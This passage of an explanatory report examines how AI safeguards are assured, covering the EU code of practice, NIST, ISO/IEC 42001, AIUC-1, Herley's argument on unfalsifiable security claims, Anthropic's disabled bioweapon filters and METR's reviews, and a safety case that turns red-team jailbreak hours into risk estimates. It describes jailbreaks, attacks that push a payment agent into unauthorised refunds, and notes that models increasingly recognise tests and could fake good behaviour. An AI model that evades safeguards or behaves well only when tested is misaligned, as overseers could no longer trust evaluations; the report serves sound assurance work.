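A provider could still choose lenient criteria. The main protection against this is a safety margin, which has to allow for weak testing, improvements in the model after the assessment, and attackers who get round the safeguards. A provider whose red team found no universal jailbreak therefore can't treat its filter as unbreakable. Samwald and colleagues do not say how large the margin should be, but the earlier calculations suggest that it should often be large, since a breach in a sixth campaign could still be fairly likely after five clean ones.

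The provider sends its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report includes the evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also states the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for release would no longer hold. It covers the outcome as well as the process, because the provider has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The report is still the provider's own argument, not a certificate, and following the Code does not conclusively show that a company has complied with the Act.

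The same chapter also calls for a second kind of red team, which attacks the company instead of the model. Providers must say which thieves and insiders their security should keep away from the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that providers must then check this security with regular outside reviews, frequent red-teaming and bug bounties. A clean result from one kind of red team provides almost no evidence about what the other kind tests. For example, even if nobody can jailbreak a model's filter, someone who steals the parameters can run the model without it.

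### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and doesn't lead to a certificate. It calls for organisations to evaluate and document how secure and resilient their AI systems are. It also calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. Organisations choose the methods and decide how much risk they will tolerate.

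NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI is more specific about attacks. It suggests about 200 actions, including red-teaming a system to see how it resists threats such as prompt injection. The team might be members of the public, experts, both, or people working with AI tools. NIST cautions that the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise, and recommends analyzing the results further before using them in governance decisions. The result of Anthropic's public challenge also depended heavily on who took part.

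NIST has matched the items in its framework to a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and an organisation that follows the framework will find much of the standard familiar. For example, NIST pairs the item on regular monitoring and review with the clauses on assessing risks, treating them and assessing an AI system's impact. An organisation could carry out all of these management processes without running a single test attack.

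### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as an Indian standard. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it sets requirements for a management system, and any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, including the bank. Its controls include deciding how to check that AI systems work as intended, but the organisation need not do this by attacking them.

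The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out what it planned and gets the results it planned. Whether a successful red-team attack counts as a failure therefore depends on how the bank words its plan. If the bank plans only to hold a red-team test every year, it has done what it planned even if the team steals £60,000. If the plan also requires a trained employee to check every payment above £10,000 before it leaves, the same theft shows that the bank missed its objective.

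A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the firms that issue the certificates. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, quotes it alongside the general rules for such firms. Auditors must at least interview people, watch activities and read records. They may also use other methods, so they could consider a red team's report. But they can record a failure only against a specific requirement, so an auditor who learns of the £60,000 theft has to work out which clause or internal procedure the bank failed to follow.

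The certifier is also unlikely to run the attack. It is not allowed to outsource certification work or to advise its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. A red team that attacks the agent and then recommends repairs would come close to giving such advice. The bank would therefore normally hire another firm and show the certifier the report.

The bank might not want to show the certifier its red-team report, since the report describes ways to steal from it. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether any information, such as records of how well controls work, will be unavailable because it is confidential. If the certifier can't audit the system properly without that information, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

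The certificate lasts three years, and auditors visit at least once a year. It must identify the version of the bank's list of chosen controls and state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A supplier that advertises "an ISO 42001-certified payment agent" breaks the rules, because the auditor certified only the management around the agent. Each audit report must also include a disclaimer that the auditors worked from a sample.

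The people who do this work need at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, but only one year of work with AI. That may be enough to judge whether the bank follows its procedures, but it seems rather little for judging whether another firm's attacks on a language model were any good.

Some other schemes mention attacks explicitly but give the organisation a lot of freedom. HITRUST, an American certification body, has drafted a requirement for its AI security certificate that organisations carry out security assessments, such as red-teaming, at least once a year and treat the risks they find. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for records of red-teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. The existence of those records shows that someone tested the system, but an auditor has to read them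 to learn what happened.

Under the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, an AI system must undergo security testing before release, and the organisation operating it should test it again before use. The standard encourages but does not require independent testers, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. HackerOne sells independent testing, so it has a reason to emphasise this part of the standard.

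### A red-teaming standard in preparation

None of these documents gives an agreed method for red-teaming AI, which is one reason two competent teams can run such different tests. The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI may eventually supply one. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), published in November 2025, adapts an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Part 3, which ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as a final draft, covers ways to verify and validate AI systems, including mathematical proof and simulation.

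Part 7 of ISO's series on testing AI covers red-teaming. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, lists it as an approved project that began on 15 April 2025, not as a published standard. The planned scope in ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* includes definitions, ways to choose objectives and routes of attack, and methods for planning and running a test. ISO describes it as technology-neutral guidance. Until it is published, a testing firm can't sensibly claim to follow it. Even after publication, a guide of this kind is unlikely to say how many successful attacks are too many.

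ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* may be more demanding, because it will contain requirements as well as guidance. It will cover how to assess systems that answer written prompts, and red-teaming is one of the methods. A working group has prepared a draft, which builds on Part 7.

An agreed method would make results easier to compare, because teams could count the same things. But it might also encourage them to try the same attacks. The defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues had mostly done well against familiar attacks, and a developer that knows exactly what a standard test contains can prepare for it.

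### A certificate that requires attacks

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to what the bank's customers might want. It combines an audit of records with attacks on the agent itself. BSI is one of the firms that audit an organisation's policies, processes and controls for the scheme. Sensiba, another auditor, says that accredited auditors review the agent's production code, settings and logs, and that the agent then faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified.

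The attacks must also be repeated. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement that third parties test at least every three months whether the agent resists producing harmful or out-of-scope outputs. AI agents change often, so this is much more useful than a test every three years.

AIUC gives an example close to the bank's in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. The risk is that an agent makes an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The organisation shows how it restricts the agent's tools, limits the size or number of transactions and records each action. An independent tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its job. This is a boundary test like those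 described earlier, and the records help to show whether the limits also applied on ordinary days.

What counts as passing is less clear. Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, has a guide called *AIUC-1 Certification* that describes using tests to identify weaknesses and then mitigating them. That is a rule about repairs, much like the PCI DSS rule for penetration tests. A customer who sees the certificate should still ask how many attacks worked in the first round, how many worked after the repairs, and whether any number of successful attacks would have prevented certification.

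Even thousands of test prompts provide limited assurance. Suppose the bank's agent blocks all 2,000 prompts in one quarter. If the prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.15%. If they came in families of 25 with the modest similarity assumed earlier, they would be equivalent to about 590 independent prompts, and the bound would rise to 0.5%. Four quarters without a failure would cut either bound by three-quarters, but only if the agent stayed the same all year and each test used new attacks. Frequent testing is most useful when a system keeps changing, which is also when combining the results is least justified.

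A fixed testing schedule can leave a change made the day after a test unchecked until the next one. In its consultation response, AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent whenever something important changes, such as its model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval thresholds. If the bank can show that the rest of the system is unchanged, it would repeat only the tests that the change affects.

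The standard lets an organisation meet some requirements with paperwork. CompliancePoint describes the requirement on preventing misuse for cyberattacks as one to "implement or document" guardrails, and the requirement on catastrophic misuse has the same wording. A reader of the certificate therefore can't assume that somebody tested every control it covers by attacking it.

Most of the available descriptions of AIUC-1 come from firms that sell the certificate, the audits or certified products. Sensiba has an interest in complaining that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether an agent's safeguards work, but the complaint is correct. The two certificates cover different things, and the bank could have good reasons to want both.

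### The same four questions

| Scheme | Is an attack compulsory? | Who attacks? | What counts as passing? | What does the document describe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for models with systemic risk | The article does not specify | No fixed mark | No certificate |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, if the release decision depends on a safeguard | The provider and, with two exceptions, outsiders | The provider's own criteria, with a safety margin | Process and outcome, in the provider's words |
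| NIST framework and supplement | No, only suggested | The organisation chooses | The organisation's own tolerance for risk | No certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Anyone the organisation hires, but probably not the certifier | Meeting the management requirements | Process |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | No, planned guidance | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | No certificate planned |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, with some tests at least every three months | Independent testers | Dealing with the weaknesses found; customers should ask about any maximum failure rate | Process, plus tests of the agent |

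The bank can use the last column to decide what to ask a supplier for. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown an auditor that it manages AI in an orderly way. The bank still needs test results to find out whether the supplier's model resists hidden instructions, whichever certificate the supplier holds.

### British guidance and graded audits

AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* (2025) gives developers voluntary advice on how to use such results. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they should stop. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are good enough, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. This resembles a small safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

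Under this approach, a failed attack is evidence only about whether the developer met the requirement it wrote down at the start. If the requirement is to stop an amateur who has a week, a month of failed attacks by experts is strong evidence, and a success by those experts may not matter much. As with the EU's code, a developer can make its task easier by choosing a weak attacker, but outsiders can at least object to that choice because the requirement is written down.

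The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance addresses the quality of the assessors. A bank that wants to hire an AI assessor can't easily tell a good one from a bad one. The government proposed a voluntary code of ethics for assessors, a description of the skills they need, and work on what information companies should give them. These proposals wouldn't require red-team tests or set a pass mark for them. They could still make test results more believable, because a test that finds no problems gives the bank almost no reason for confidence if the testers' skill is unknown.

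Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 that audits of the leading AI companies should come in four grades, called AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The levels grade how far a reader can trust the auditor's findings, whereas Common Criteria grades the strength of the attacker a product can resist. An audit at the highest level could therefore find, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible.

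## Is adversarial testing the only way to assure a control?

Many of these schemes do not require an organisation to red-team a control to show that it works. If red-team testing is the only way to assure a control, their certificates are worth much less than buyers think.

### The case for "only"

A control can exist on paper without working. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organisations now use AI and most have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. The bank could write its approval rule, train its staff and get the board's signature before anyone has closely examined a single invoice, and an auditor who read only the documents would find everything in order.

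An attacker also chooses where to attack. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) quotes a textbook's "principle of easiest penetration", which says that an intruder "must be expected to use any available means of penetration". If there are twenty ways to get a fraudulent payment out of the bank and reviewers have closed nineteen, a fraudster who finds the twentieth will use it every time, so the bank is not 95% safe. Reviewers tend to work through a list, and the open route is probably one that nobody put on it, but a red team can try routes that aren't on the list.

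Records can show that a control ran, but not that it would withstand an attack, because a careless approver can leave the same records as a careful one.

Hardly anyone seems to argue in print that adversarial testing is the only way to assure a control, though some come close. The ECB, a regulator that doesn't sell tests, says banks need realistic attacks to get appropriate assurance that they can withstand skilled criminals. Other supporters, such as HackerOne, do sell testing and gain more if customers think it is the only method rather than one of several, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

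The best evidence for the claim is probably the re-test of twelve AI defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect until researchers made a serious effort to break them. But the original developers had also attacked those defences, only weakly. The study shows that weak attacks are poor evidence that a defence works, and it did not compare attacks with audits or reviews.

### A claim that nothing could refute

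Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proved that no observation can refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require an example that is secure without the measure, meaning that it will never let a bad outcome happen, and nobody can observe that. Herley had used a password of six lower-case characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but someone could still guess it later.

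To say that some measure is necessary is to say that everything in the set has it. Refuting this claim would require producing a member of the set that lacks the measure, which nobody can do because nobody can observe that anything is a member. The proof works for any measure and any kind of bad outcome, as long as the claim sets no time limit.

"A control that no red team has attacked is insecure" is a claim of this kind. To refute it, the bank would need a control that no red team has attacked and that will never fail. Ten years without a loss would not be enough, because a believer could always say the fraud is still to come. By contrast, a claim with a deadline, such as "Every approval rule that no red team has attacked will lose money within a year," could turn out to be false by next December.

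The proof shows that if the claim about untested controls is false, we could never learn this from experience, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Herley also points out how easily people arrive at such claims. Suppose there is good evidence that controls which survive strong attacks hold up well afterwards. Someone can then add "and only those controls do" without any risk that an observation will contradict the addition.

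### Ways round the proof

One could define "secure" as meeting a list of goals, such as blocking every attack in the bank's threat model. People can observe whether a control meets these goals, so the claim that only red-teamed controls meet them becomes refutable. But an attacker may do something the list doesn't cover, and the bank would then lose money while its control still counted as "secure". The claim no longer covers what the bank wants, which is to keep its money.

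Another option is to call a control secure if a bad outcome *cannot* happen. Nobody can observe that either, though mathematicians can sometimes prove it from assumptions about the attacker. Herley divides these assumptions into two kinds. A successful attack will expose a mistaken assumption of the first kind, such as that an attacker can't solve some hard mathematical problem. But nothing can ever disprove an assumption of the second kind, such as that an attacker can get the password file, because an attacker who hasn't done it yet might do it later. Claims that a measure is necessary rest on the second kind.

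A more modest claim is that red-team tests make a bank safer. If a study found equal losses at banks that run such tests and banks that don't, a supporter of testing could still explain the result away. The criminals may have used an easier route that neither group had closed. Or the fraud may be too rare to show up in the comparison. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a researcher might have to follow millions of users for several years to see a difference.

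Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a difference should appear. For example, a testing firm could predict that among banks that receive at least a thousand forged invoices a year, those that run a red-team test and repair what it finds will lose less in the following year than those that only have an audit. If the losses are about the same, the firm was wrong. Conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" don't help, because the firm could always explain a failed prediction by saying that the attackers were not motivated enough.

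An organisation that accepts claims that can't be refuted will keep adding measures and never drop any. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π. Experts have no agreed way to rank such advice, and Herley cites a survey in which 231 of them disagreed widely. If the bank accepts that every control needs a red team, it can't consistently reject a consultant's claim that every control needs a mathematical proof, and it can't afford both.

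The proof counts equally against auditors who say that nobody is secure without a certificate. It does not apply to claims that a test is *sufficient*. For example, the claim that "a control that survives twelve weeks of attack will also survive the next year" may be too optimistic, but a single theft in that year would refute it.

### Being insecure and having no evidence

Someone who says that only red-teaming assures a control could mean that an untested programme gives no grounds for confidence. That is a claim about what people know, and it differs from the claim that an untested programme is insecure, which is about the controls themselves.

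An untested control can be as secure as a tested one. Suppose the bank runs two identical copies of its filter in identical surroundings, and a red team attacks only one. The copies are equally secure because they are the same software. The bank learns something from the test, but what it learns applies to both copies.

Herley's proof does not directly apply to the claim that only an attack provides grounds for confidence. The bank's evidence already exists, so people can examine it without having to observe the whole future. They can ask of each source, as Kaur does of a clean result, whether the evidence would be more likely if the control worked than if it didn't. One source that passes this test is enough to refute the claim.

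A full check of a reliable payment log gives the bank better grounds than any attack could for saying that every large payment had an approval. The claim about confidence is therefore false if read strictly. It may still be true, or nearly true, of particular controls, depending on how good the other evidence about them is.

### What the other sources can do

An architecture review examines how the parts of a system fit together. A reviewer might see that the agent can write to the database where staff record their approvals, which means the agent could approve its own payments. The bank can then fix this before building anything, whereas a red team might need weeks to find the same fault. But the review won't show that the approver is exhausted on Fridays, and a reviewer who finds no fault may have missed one, just as a red team may.

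A configuration review checks how people have set the system up. Anthropic's bioweapon filters show why this matters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in its August Risk Report that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Some 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there was nothing to monitor.

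Even a highly skilled red team that attacked these filters through Anthropic's public products would have found them running. Someone comparing the settings on every route to the models could have found the gap in an afternoon. The Next Web does not report how Anthropic found it. A red team with a wide enough scope might also have found it, by getting a member hired as a contractor. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got such a job before April 2026.

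Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. Engineers could try to prove that the bank's payment software never releases more than £10,000 without a recorded approval, whatever the inputs. No number of attacks can show that. But the proof might assume that nobody can forge an approval record, and a red team is well placed to test that assumption. Engineers couldn't prove that the input filter catches every hidden instruction, because nobody can define a hidden instruction precisely enough for a proof.

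Records, whether an auditor samples them or a computer reads them all, are the main evidence of what has already happened. After Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent in those eleven months to find out whether anybody had used the gap to get help with a weapon. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

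No red team could have answered Anthropic's question, because attacking a filter today doesn't show what people did last year. The answer depends on how reliably the model flagged dangerous conversations, which Anthropic could check by hiding some known examples among the transcripts. Anthropic did not find the episode wholly reassuring, and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

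Monitoring collects evidence from real attackers, whose methods and motives no tester can fully imitate. If the bank's monitoring catches 50 real forgeries in a year, the bank learns more about its fraudsters than it could from a threat model. A month without alerts is much harder to interpret. It could mean that nobody attacked, that the filter stopped everything, or that the monitoring missed a theft. To tell these apart, the bank has to send some fake frauds through and see whether the alarm goes off, which is a small adversarial test.

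Incident data are the only source that directly measures harm, but they take a long time to accumulate. If successful frauds happen at a steady average rate, a bank that has had none for three years can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above about one a year. A hundred similar banks that share their data and have no successful frauds in one year can rule out a rate above about three per hundred banks a year. These limits are useful for setting a budget, but the rate can jump when fraudsters find a new method, and the data leave out frauds that nobody noticed.

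An incident can also reveal which control was weak. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models they were not supposed to use. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but it apparently had not noticed the intrusion on its own. A red team might have produced the same evidence without anyone misusing a model.

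### What security professionals think

In 2015 a team at Lancaster University that included Knowles asked 115 security professionals about twenty ways to assess controls. In *The Economics of Assurance Activities* (Such, Gouglidis and colleagues, 2015), attacks came out on top:

| Method | Rated excellent or very good | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | 63% | 56 |
| Red-team exercise | 52% | 42 |
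| Architecture review | 47% | 63 |
| Formal verification | 31% | 32 |
| Configuration review | 28% | 57 |
| Review of policies and procedures | 24% | 71 |
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 22% | 40 |
| Public review, including bug bounties | 16% | 26 |

These figures give some support to people who favour attacks, but they don't show that attacks are the only way to assure a control. Nearly half of those who rated architecture review thought it very good or excellent, and with so few answers, its five-point gap behind red-team exercises could easily be chance. Respondents also rated one kind of attack, social engineering, slightly below reading the policies, even though the bank may be most vulnerable to a phone call to a tired approver.

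The figures are respondents' perceptions. About 64% of the respondents were security practitioners, such as penetration testers and security architects, and only about 10% were auditors. Many were therefore rating their own work, though they also knew it well, and more than half had at least 15 years in the industry. Respondents rated how effective each method was "in achieving its objectives", and the objectives differ. A policy reviewer who finds the policies complete may have done as good a job as a penetration tester who breaks in, but the result is less likely to impress people.

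Such and colleagues also looked for good combinations of methods. The highest-scoring set of four mixed attack with review, combining penetration tests, vulnerability scans, architecture review and policy review. The researchers calculated its score by multiplying the ratings of the individual methods. Nobody rated the set as a whole, so the score can't show whether the methods make up for each other's weaknesses. The fourth-ranked set included no attack methods, only threat assessment, architecture review, interviews and policy review.

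Respondents' answers about which methods go well together are a better guide. Policy review was among the three most popular choices to pair with 13 of the other 19 methods, penetration testing with five, and red-team exercises with none. The professionals thought little of policy review by itself but still wanted it alongside many other methods. That makes sense if a tester needs to know what a control is supposed to do before deciding whether it failed.

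The researchers also matched the methods to the 35 groups of controls in ISO/IEC 27001. For most groups they found between five and ten methods that could contribute, most often review, interview and observation. They based these matches on judgement rather than measurement, and did not mean that all the methods work equally well. The survey is more than ten years old, used a hypothetical company of about 250 employees, and did not cover record sampling, monitoring or incident data.

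### A fault that reviewers found without an attack

A company's report on its own risks is a governance control too, because its directors and outsiders rely on it to judge whether to worry. In Anthropic's case, reviewers found a fault in such a report's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and they found it by reading internal evidence. A large speed-up could mean dangerous abilities arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for.

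*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

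The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was still misleading, because a reader would be unlikely to guess that the company was so close to the threshold or might have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

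METR reached these conclusions without attacking anything. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and staff interviews. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It is hard to see what a red team could have attacked, and no jailbreak would have revealed that a private document was less confident than the public one.

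Earlier in the year, reviewers had found another fault in the same way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) judged that the conclusion of Anthropic's February report was inadequately supported because it rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic also had one of its models, Mythos 5, check the August report against internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the model's review criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer, but Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair.

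Review has weaknesses that a red-team attack does not. METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. A company that wanted to deceive its reviewers could withhold the most embarrassing files, but a red team can break into a system even if its owner insists that it is secure.

Outsiders also can't check much of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. Most of the team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. The finding about the August report is more secure than this estimate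 because it only requires comparing what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately.

### Where the claim is strong, weak or false

The claim is strong for controls that must withstand deliberate attack, if nobody can list the possible attacks in advance. At the bank, this covers the input filter, the approver's ability to spot a forgery, and the monitoring's ability to catch a fraud that looks like normal business. Reviews can reveal some faults in these controls, but they can't show that the controls would hold. Attacks by real fraudsters can provide that evidence instead of a red team, but the bank loses money when they succeed and may not notice the theft.

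The claim is weak for controls that follow a precise rule. A proof or a complete check of the log can provide most of the assurance for the £10,000 limit, and a configuration review can provide much of it for the agent's permissions. An attack is still useful for checking the assumptions, such as that nobody can forge an approval record. Similarly, for the incident procedure, a drill can show how fast staff stop the agent even if everyone knows the fraud is imaginary, though an unannounced drill gives better evidence.

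When a duty involves no attacker, the bank can assure it without adversarial testing. It can use minutes, records and statistics to establish whether the board met, whether the board received accurate figures, and whether the agent treats small foreign suppliers fairly.

Claims about a whole governance programme usually contain parts of all these kinds. The claim "Our controls keep fraud losses below £100,000 a year" depends on the filter resisting new tricks, the payment limit working every time, and the board hiring enough approvers. An attack is nearly essential for testing the filter but almost useless for judging whether the board will hire enough approvers. If the bank hires a red team to assure the whole claim, it will get good evidence about some parts and may wrongly assume that the rest is fine.

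## What must a red-team report contain to support a claim about a control?

A red team's findings can support a claim as broad as one about yearly fraud losses only if someone explains how they fit together with the payment log, the software settings and the staff records. Engineers in some dangerous industries give this kind of explanation in a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case to AI, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls such cases an "aspirational north star".

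### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with one claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. The bank might claim that a forged invoice is unlikely to result in a payment of more than £10,000. This is true if the payment software always requires approval above that amount, nobody can fake an approval, and the approvers recognise forgeries. A proof or a complete check of the log could support the claim about the software, and a red-team result would support the claim about the approvers.

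The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The result "No team got a forged invoice approved" supports the claim "The approvers recognise forgeries" only if the forgeries were as good as a criminal's and the approvers didn't know about the test. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that omits the argument. It presents evidence directly after the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, so readers can't tell which assumptions to check.

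The structure also shows what a change affects. If the bank replaces half its approvers, it needs a new red-team test, but its proof about the software still holds.

### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer claims that, with its safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm.

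Experts write a set of requests that such a novice would make. Each member of the red team then tries to get useful answers, using any wording and taking the requests in any order. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's) and records how long the member spent getting round the safeguards. One member might get five answers in ten hours and twenty in sixty hours. The developer combines the members' curves of progress over time and extends them to longer attacks.

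Some safeguards, such as account bans, are awkward to test this way. If the developer banned testers' accounts whenever they looked suspicious, the testers would spend most of their time opening new ones. Instead, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team can't use.

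The developer then works out how much the safeguards delay a novice. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day, and getting round the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra time *E*(*r*). If *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) is the chance of success after working for time *t* with an unprotected assistant, the chance with safeguards is given by

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

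In other words, the novice has the same chance of success after the same number of answers, but needs longer to get them. The safeguards reduce harm because some people give up. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from one success, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* with the protected assistant, subtracts *R* for a world without the assistant, and compares the difference with its limit.

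Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Each year 100 novices try to write a destructive computer virus, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. The work takes 30 days with the unprotected assistant, and the red team's results suggest that the safeguards add 50 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
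| No assistant | 120 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 40 | 4 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 80 | 5 | 0.5 |

The protected assistant adds 0.3 successes a year. If a better red team had found that the safeguards add only 20 days, and 15 novices would persist for the resulting 50 days, the assistant would add 1.3 successes a year. The estimate of harm would be more than four times as high for the same safeguards.

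After release, somebody may publish a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The developer therefore keeps the red team working, lets it search the internet and black markets for new methods, and promises to fix any dangerous weakness or restrict access within a month. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards with their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a month was fast enough.

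### The assumptions that matter most

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their risk model and say that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. The model assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. If more people try because the assistant exists, *a* goes up and the model underestimates the harm. The model also assumes that attempts are independent, which stops being true when novices share a jailbreak.

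The estimate also depends heavily on how long novices will persist, which no red team can measure. In the example above, if 15 of the 100 novices, rather than five, would work for 80 days, the expected successes with safeguards would triple. The developer has to ask experts how long novices would persist. Expert judgement is also the only evidence listed for two other important claims: that the test requests are representative and that the risk model is cautious.

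The case also assumes that the red team is better at evading safeguards than the average novice. To make this likely, the developer hires people with a record of such work, pays bonuses for success, drops those who do much worse than the others, and employs nobody who owns shares in the company. But a novice far better than average could still evade the safeguards sooner than estimated.

Finally, the assistant has to behave the same way in the test as in use. Part of the evidence for this is that models in May 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Models have since become much better at recognising tests, so a developer would need new evidence today.

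Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm. This is a problem for the bank, because a single forged invoice can cost it £60,000, and a promise to respond within a month would not recover the money. The bank can still use the method to work out how much effort a fraud takes and how many fraudsters would make that effort.

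### Objections to safety cases

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers start their safety cases too late. In their view, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence. A developer that only tests a finished model risks "paper safety", in which the safety case rubber-stamps a decision. The example by Clymer and colleagues partly avoids this objection because its red team keeps working after release. But it starts from the finished model and doesn't address whether the developer could have kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

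*Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a collection of researchers' views, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's worry that writing safety cases puts researchers in the frame of arguing that a model is safe. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt also objects to tests that would go into a safety case if they indicated safety but would change nobody's actions if they indicated danger.

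Clymer, quoted in the same collection, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Trying to write a safety case shows researchers which dangers their tests can't rule out, such as a fault too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. But Clymer thinks policy should focus for now on risk reports, in which companies describe the risks they see without having to convince anyone that their models are safe. Buhl and colleagues, also quoted there, support safety cases but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work. The bank can at least address Greenblatt's second worry by writing down before the test what it will do if a team succeeds.

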